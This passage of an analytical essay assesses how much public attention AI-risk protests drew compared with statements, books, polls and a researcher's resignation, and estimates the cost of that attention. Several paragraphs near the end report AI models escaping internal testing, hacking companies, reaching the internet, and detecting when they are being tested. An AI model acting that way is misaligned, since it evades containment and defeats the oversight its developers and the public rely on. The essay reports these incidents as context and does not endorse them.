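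Climate and animal rights campaigners also have polling timed to their protests, which AI protesters lack. Social Change Lab commissioned YouGov to survey about 2,000 people in Britain before, during and after a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion in spring 2022. Rogers, Özden and colleagues used polling to study Animal Rising's disruption of the 2023 Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race. They found that the public gave more thought to animal issues afterwards, though they describe the overall signals as mixed.

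PauseAI could have done the same for its protests of May 2024 and February 2025, which it planned in advance. Surveys a few days apart would have excluded most of what happened in AI over the 20 months between the Observatory's waves. Each survey would also have needed far more than 300 people. With awareness at 15%, two surveys of 300 would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise of about 9 points, and two surveys of 2,000 would have the same chance of detecting a rise of a little over 3 points. In the United States, 3 points is nearly 8 million people. Even a survey as large as YouGov's would probably have missed the effect of a protest that reached only the readers of one or two magazines.

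## How did protest compare with other sources of attention to AI risk?

Warnings from people inside the AI industry have drawn far more attention to AI risk than any protest has. One researcher's resignation post had more than 150 million views two days after it appeared in September 2026, while the 2025 hunger strikes led to about ten original reports. Nobody has counted the coverage of protests, letters, resignations and books by a single method, so the size of the gap is unclear.

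### How much AI news concerns harm

All of these sources compete for the small part of AI news that mentions harm. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) examined 91,930 English-language articles published by 266 news sites in 30 countries between January 2020 and 1 June 2023. The researchers used a language model to list the harms each article attributed to AI, and it found some in 17,590 articles, or 19.1%. They sorted the harms into ten topics, such as privacy, security and economic effects, none of which is extinction. The sample stops two days after the extinction statement of 30 May 2023, so it misses nearly all the coverage of that statement.

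The share looks higher in Allaham and colleagues' later study of six countries, which found harms in 12,385 of 31,252 articles (about 40%) from January 2022 to October 2024. Some of the increase may be real, since ChatGPT came out during that period. But the later study also used a newer model to find the harms and covered a different set of countries, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

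The later study has no separate category for extinction either. Its closest category, on the safety and failures of AI systems, covers both the end of humanity and chatbots with weak safeguards. It appeared in 20.0% of the American articles that reported harms and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, the two highest shares. Multiplying by 40% suggests that at most about 8% of AI news dealt with any kind of AI failure, and extinction can only be part of that. A biological attack planned with AI would fall under misuse instead, but the researchers mention very few articles about one. In the American examples, extinction came up mainly in right-leaning outlets. Harrison's figure of 5% for articles up to 2020 is in the same range.

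Few voters considered AI their top issue, even after a summer in which it was constantly in the news. According to Mehlman (2026), in *Six-Chart Sunday*, a Pew survey in July 2026 found that no more than 4% of voters named AI, and no larger a share named data centres.

### The statements of 2023

Three warnings from well-known people came within about ten weeks in 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of 22 March had more than 1,000 signatures, including Yoshua Bengio's and Elon Musk's, when the press began covering it. On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google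 DeepMind and Anthropic.

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk less about extinction, but they consider this statement the most successful attempt so far to draw public and media attention to the idea. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at about the same time.

Signing the statement took a few minutes and required little sacrifice. Pollsters continued to ask people whether they agreed with its exact sentence. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters did, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares (2026) report both figures in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and put the same sentence to an audience in March 2026. The statement also helped protesters, because reporters could mention that Dario Amodei had signed it, which made the man fasting outside Anthropic's door look much less eccentric.

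The Bletchley summit in November 2023 had the most powerful participants of any event considered here. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and reporters came from all over the world. The summit barely affected searches for "AI extinction", perhaps because a declaration by governments gave people little to look up.

### A scenario, a book and another statement

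In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might surpass its makers. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. The story format made it easy to adapt, and the YouTube channel AI in Context turned it into a video that drew millions of views.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and is the only source in this comparison with a published before-and-after test. Soares spoke about the book at Harvard in March 2026, then took counterarguments from the physics teacher Greg Kestin and questions from the audience, in an event lasting about an hour. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.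 Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

These results should be discounted because people who go to a talk with that title on a Wednesday evening are already interested, as their starting average shows. Some may have felt they ought to move towards the speaker's view, and there was no comparison group. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. The average change of about six points is a better guide than the median, which the abstract emphasises. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven ranges, so it moved up by only one range. Still, the book brought 180 people into a room for an hour of argument, whereas passers-by rarely give a picket more than a minute or two.

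The Future of Life Institute published a second statement in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 800 people had signed at its launch, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The call for a ban was much closer to what PauseAI and Stop AI had been demanding at their protests than the 2023 sentence about priorities was.

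The table compares these sources with two of the better-covered protests. "No count" means that coverage was clearly wide but nobody seems to have measured it.

| Source | People involved | Known coverage | How long it lasted | Searches for "AI extinction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 1,000 at first, including Bengio and Musk | No count | Not measured | No separate peak reported |
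| Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | One of the field's most famous scientists | The New York Times first; no count | Not measured | No separate peak reported |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds, including three AI company heads | No count | Researchers still using the wording in 2026 | Highest peak, 2021 to September 2025 |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No count | Not measured | Little effect |
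| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A small team led by a former OpenAI researcher | No count | Not measured | No separate peak reported |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Two authors | No count | Public talks six months later | Overlaps with the hunger strikes |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 800 at first, including Hinton and Prince Harry | No count | Not measured | Published chart ends earlier |
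| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Four, none famous | About ten original reports | Mostly one week | Unknown |
| London march, February 2026 | About 300 | Six known outlets | Last known piece seven weeks later | Unknown |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | One researcher, publicly backed by colleagues | At least a dozen outlets | At least a week | Unknown |

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

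Coxon had worked at OpenAI for over two years and at Anthropic for four months when he resigned on the evening of 8 September 2026. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PBS News Hour reported that the post had more than 70 million views the next day, and Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that it had reached 150 million by 10 September.

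Press coverage followed at once. Huamani (2026) reported the story for the Associated Press in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, and Coxon gave interviews to Bret Baier on Fox News and to Anderson Cooper. The Daily Wire, which was hostile to the message, also listed stories in Variety, TIME and NBC News. Mehlman wrote that the post launched "1,000 op-eds", presumably not a literal count. One of them, by Peggy Noonan in The Wall Street Journal, was headlined "Pause AI for Humanity's Sake". Anyone who counts PauseAI's coverage by searching for its name would now have to exclude that op-ed.

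Coxon's warning got more attention because prominent people responded to it, and each response was a new story. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on keeping AI aligned with human aims, backed Coxon in public and put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) judged that this made the warning "vastly more explosive". Senators commented within two days. Amodei published a plan for slowing down, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, credited the chief executives with increasing attention further. Reichstadter had no such help, and Anthropic ignored him.

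Insider status alone did not guarantee wide attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon with two people who had earlier quit over safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" in a post that drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about one million views in 48 hours. Coxon was no more senior than either of them, but his post drew roughly 150 times as many views as Sharma's in about the same time.

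Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public had turned against data centres. Polls showed opinion changing in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of people opposed having one nearby. As a result, many readers already distrusted the industry. He also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. An early burst of sharing, perhaps due to luck, can set one off. Cascades can spread true and false warnings equally easily, so the number of views is not evidence about whether Coxon is right.

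The anger over data centres explains the contrast with 2024 better than the contrast with Sharma, who resigned just as opinion was turning. September also differed from February because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that models had escaped from internal testing. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that the models had hacked companies. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies then asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development; Fortune (2026) puts the number above 1,300. Hinton in 2023 had to ask people to imagine a system escaping its makers, whereas Coxon could refer to news that readers had seen that summer.

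Reporters themselves linked the incidents to the resignation. Fortune said the incidents had spooked researchers inside the labs, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentioned the resignation alongside AI systems that had broken out of their test environments to reach the internet. Coxon told Axios that models are becoming harder to monitor and can now detect when someone is testing them. The incidents are at least as good an explanation as data centres, but Hubinger's support was also new, and comparing two resignations cannot separate the effects of the three.

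Nobody planned the incidents as publicity, but they gave protesters material, as with the pink-vested "rogue agents" in Bellevue in August. They also changed what the wider backlash was about. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that until Coxon resigned, opposition to AI had centred on problems people could see, such as lost jobs, deepfakes and power bills.

The effect of all this on public opinion is less clear. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after the post, found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but there is no matching poll from just before the post. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but stayed flat among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%. Conservatives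 heard the warnings of those three years too, so the difference suggests that attitudes to AI companies and to politics also affect who becomes worried.

### What the attention cost

The best published estimates of what attention to AI risk costs are about YouTube. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, worked out how much viewing AI safety channels got for each dollar, counting the creators' time as a cost even when nobody paid them. They used this formula:

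quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The last three terms are judgements. The audience term is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence. Fidelity compares a minute of the video with a minute by Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the rater wants viewers to hear. In the authors' example, someone who mainly wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety might give a "pause AI" video only 0.5.

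| Way of getting attention | Minutes per dollar | Includes judgements of quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels | 150 to 300 | Yes |
| Robert Miles's channel | About 32 | No |
| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 | No |
| Promoting a video on YouTube | About 8 | No |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | About 8 | No |

The 20- to 40-fold gap between the first and fourth rows overstates the advantage of a good channel over advertising, because the higher figure includes weights and the lower one doesn't. Miles's videos had an estimated 31.6 million viewer minutes for an estimated $1 million, about four times what the same money would buy in promotion. The rest of his lead comes from the weight of 12 that Abramovitch gave his audience, partly because several people said he was the reason they worked in AI safety. The estimate of viewer minutes is uncertain,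 since it assumes that people watched a third of each video. The advertising figures also leave out the cost of making the advertisement.

Michaël Trazzi, the London hunger striker, was among the video makers in the ranking. He argued that it underestimated how much his videos were watched by a factor of about ten, and that his short videos had cost $8,000, not $24,000. These corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch replied that the true cost was nearer $26,000, because Trazzi had worked for weeks without pay before his grant. That change alone would lower the score from 389 to about 120. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* happens to use the same round figure of 120 viewer minutes per dollar for AI safety video in general.

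The next table gives a rough cost for protesters' time, using the $2,000 a week that Trazzi had asked funders for to make videos. It counts a week as 40 hours for short actions and as seven days for fasting and jail. It also shows how many people would have to spend two minutes each on news of the protest to match the attention that the same money would buy in YouTube promotion, at 8 minutes per dollar.

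| Action | Time given | Cost at $2,000 a week | Readers needed to match promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels, May 2023 | 5 people for 75 minutes | About $300 | About 1,250 |
| Kaufmyn's sentence | About 7 days in jail and up to 128 hours of community service | About $8,400 | About 34,000 |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | At least 66 days in total | About $19,000 | About 75,000 |

The number of readers needed is the cost × 8 ÷ 2. The prices leave out travel, planning and lawyers, and, for Kaufmyn, eighteen months of hearings. They also leave out what matters most to the person involved, such as a criminal record or fainting on a London pavement.

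On these assumptions, the Brussels protest was more cost-effective than advertising, because Politico's article must have had more than 1,250 readers. The hunger strikes probably were too, since they needed 75,000 readers to match advertising, or only 7,500 for each of the ten or so original stories, and Business Insider alone may have had more than that. To match a good video, at 120 minutes per dollar, the strikes would have needed over a million readers. Most protests produced no known story, so counting only the ones that did makes protest look more cost-effective than it was. PauseAI's whole budget of up to $600,000 over three years would have bought about 4.8 million minutes of promotion, though the money also paid for conferences, lobbying and much else.

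Coxon's post is hard to place on this scale because a view on X may last only a moment. If each of the 150 million views lasted one second, they would total 2.5 million minutes, or more than $300,000 worth of promotion, not counting any television interviews. But the post was not free. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, so he may have given up more than PauseAI has ever spent, though he still had his OpenAI shares.

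### What a protest can add

Insiders have an advantage over protesters because they can report what they have seen. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, still valued Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he complained that the media rarely separate this kind of testimony from a researcher's guesses about the future. Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, could offer a jury only such guesses, and her lawyers had to call an expert to support them.

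The same closeness makes people suspicious. Many readers took Hubinger's support for Coxon as "fear marketing" by a company about to sell shares, and Coxon felt he had to deny that the warning was a stunt. Reichstadter could not be accused of trying to raise Anthropic's valuation. Fasting, or going to jail at 69, shows sincerity in a way that signing a statement does not, although Samin's objection that a fast conveys fear better than reasons still applies. Coxon showed his sincerity and conveyed his reasons by walking away from his shares, but few protesters have anything comparable to give up.

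Protests also give news outlets pictures, such as Reichstadter's chalkboard or the chain on OpenAI's doors, whereas the letters and statements of 2023 were lists of names on a web page. Prosecutions of protesters can also bring reporters back, as they did for eighteen months after Stop AI's blockade of February 2025, long after a letter would have stopped being news in San Francisco.

Forlini's main complaint about Coxon was that he left people anxious and did not tell them what to do. Protest groups can offer people a meeting to attend, which may be the strongest argument for protest in a year when insiders supply so much of the alarm. The weakness of protest is its demand. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests against future superintelligence can rally only so many people when they ask for something as hedged as a promise to pause if everyone else does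 too. The nationwide protests of July 2026 were about data centres. If Lichtenberg is right about why Coxon's post spread, those campaigns against electricity bills and building sites did more than the protests about extinction to prepare people for his warning.

Movements can at least schedule their protests, but they can't arrange for a researcher to resign or a model to escape, and most resignations get far fewer than 150 million views. Trazzi hoped that a hunger striker at the door would start arguments among employees, which might lead some of them to resign. Coxon's resignation is the obvious test of this. He was probably working for OpenAI when Stop AI chained its doors, though that was on a Saturday, and he joined Anthropic months after Reichstadter had gone home. When Axios asked why he quit, he talked about the pressure to race and about models that can detect when they are being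 tested.
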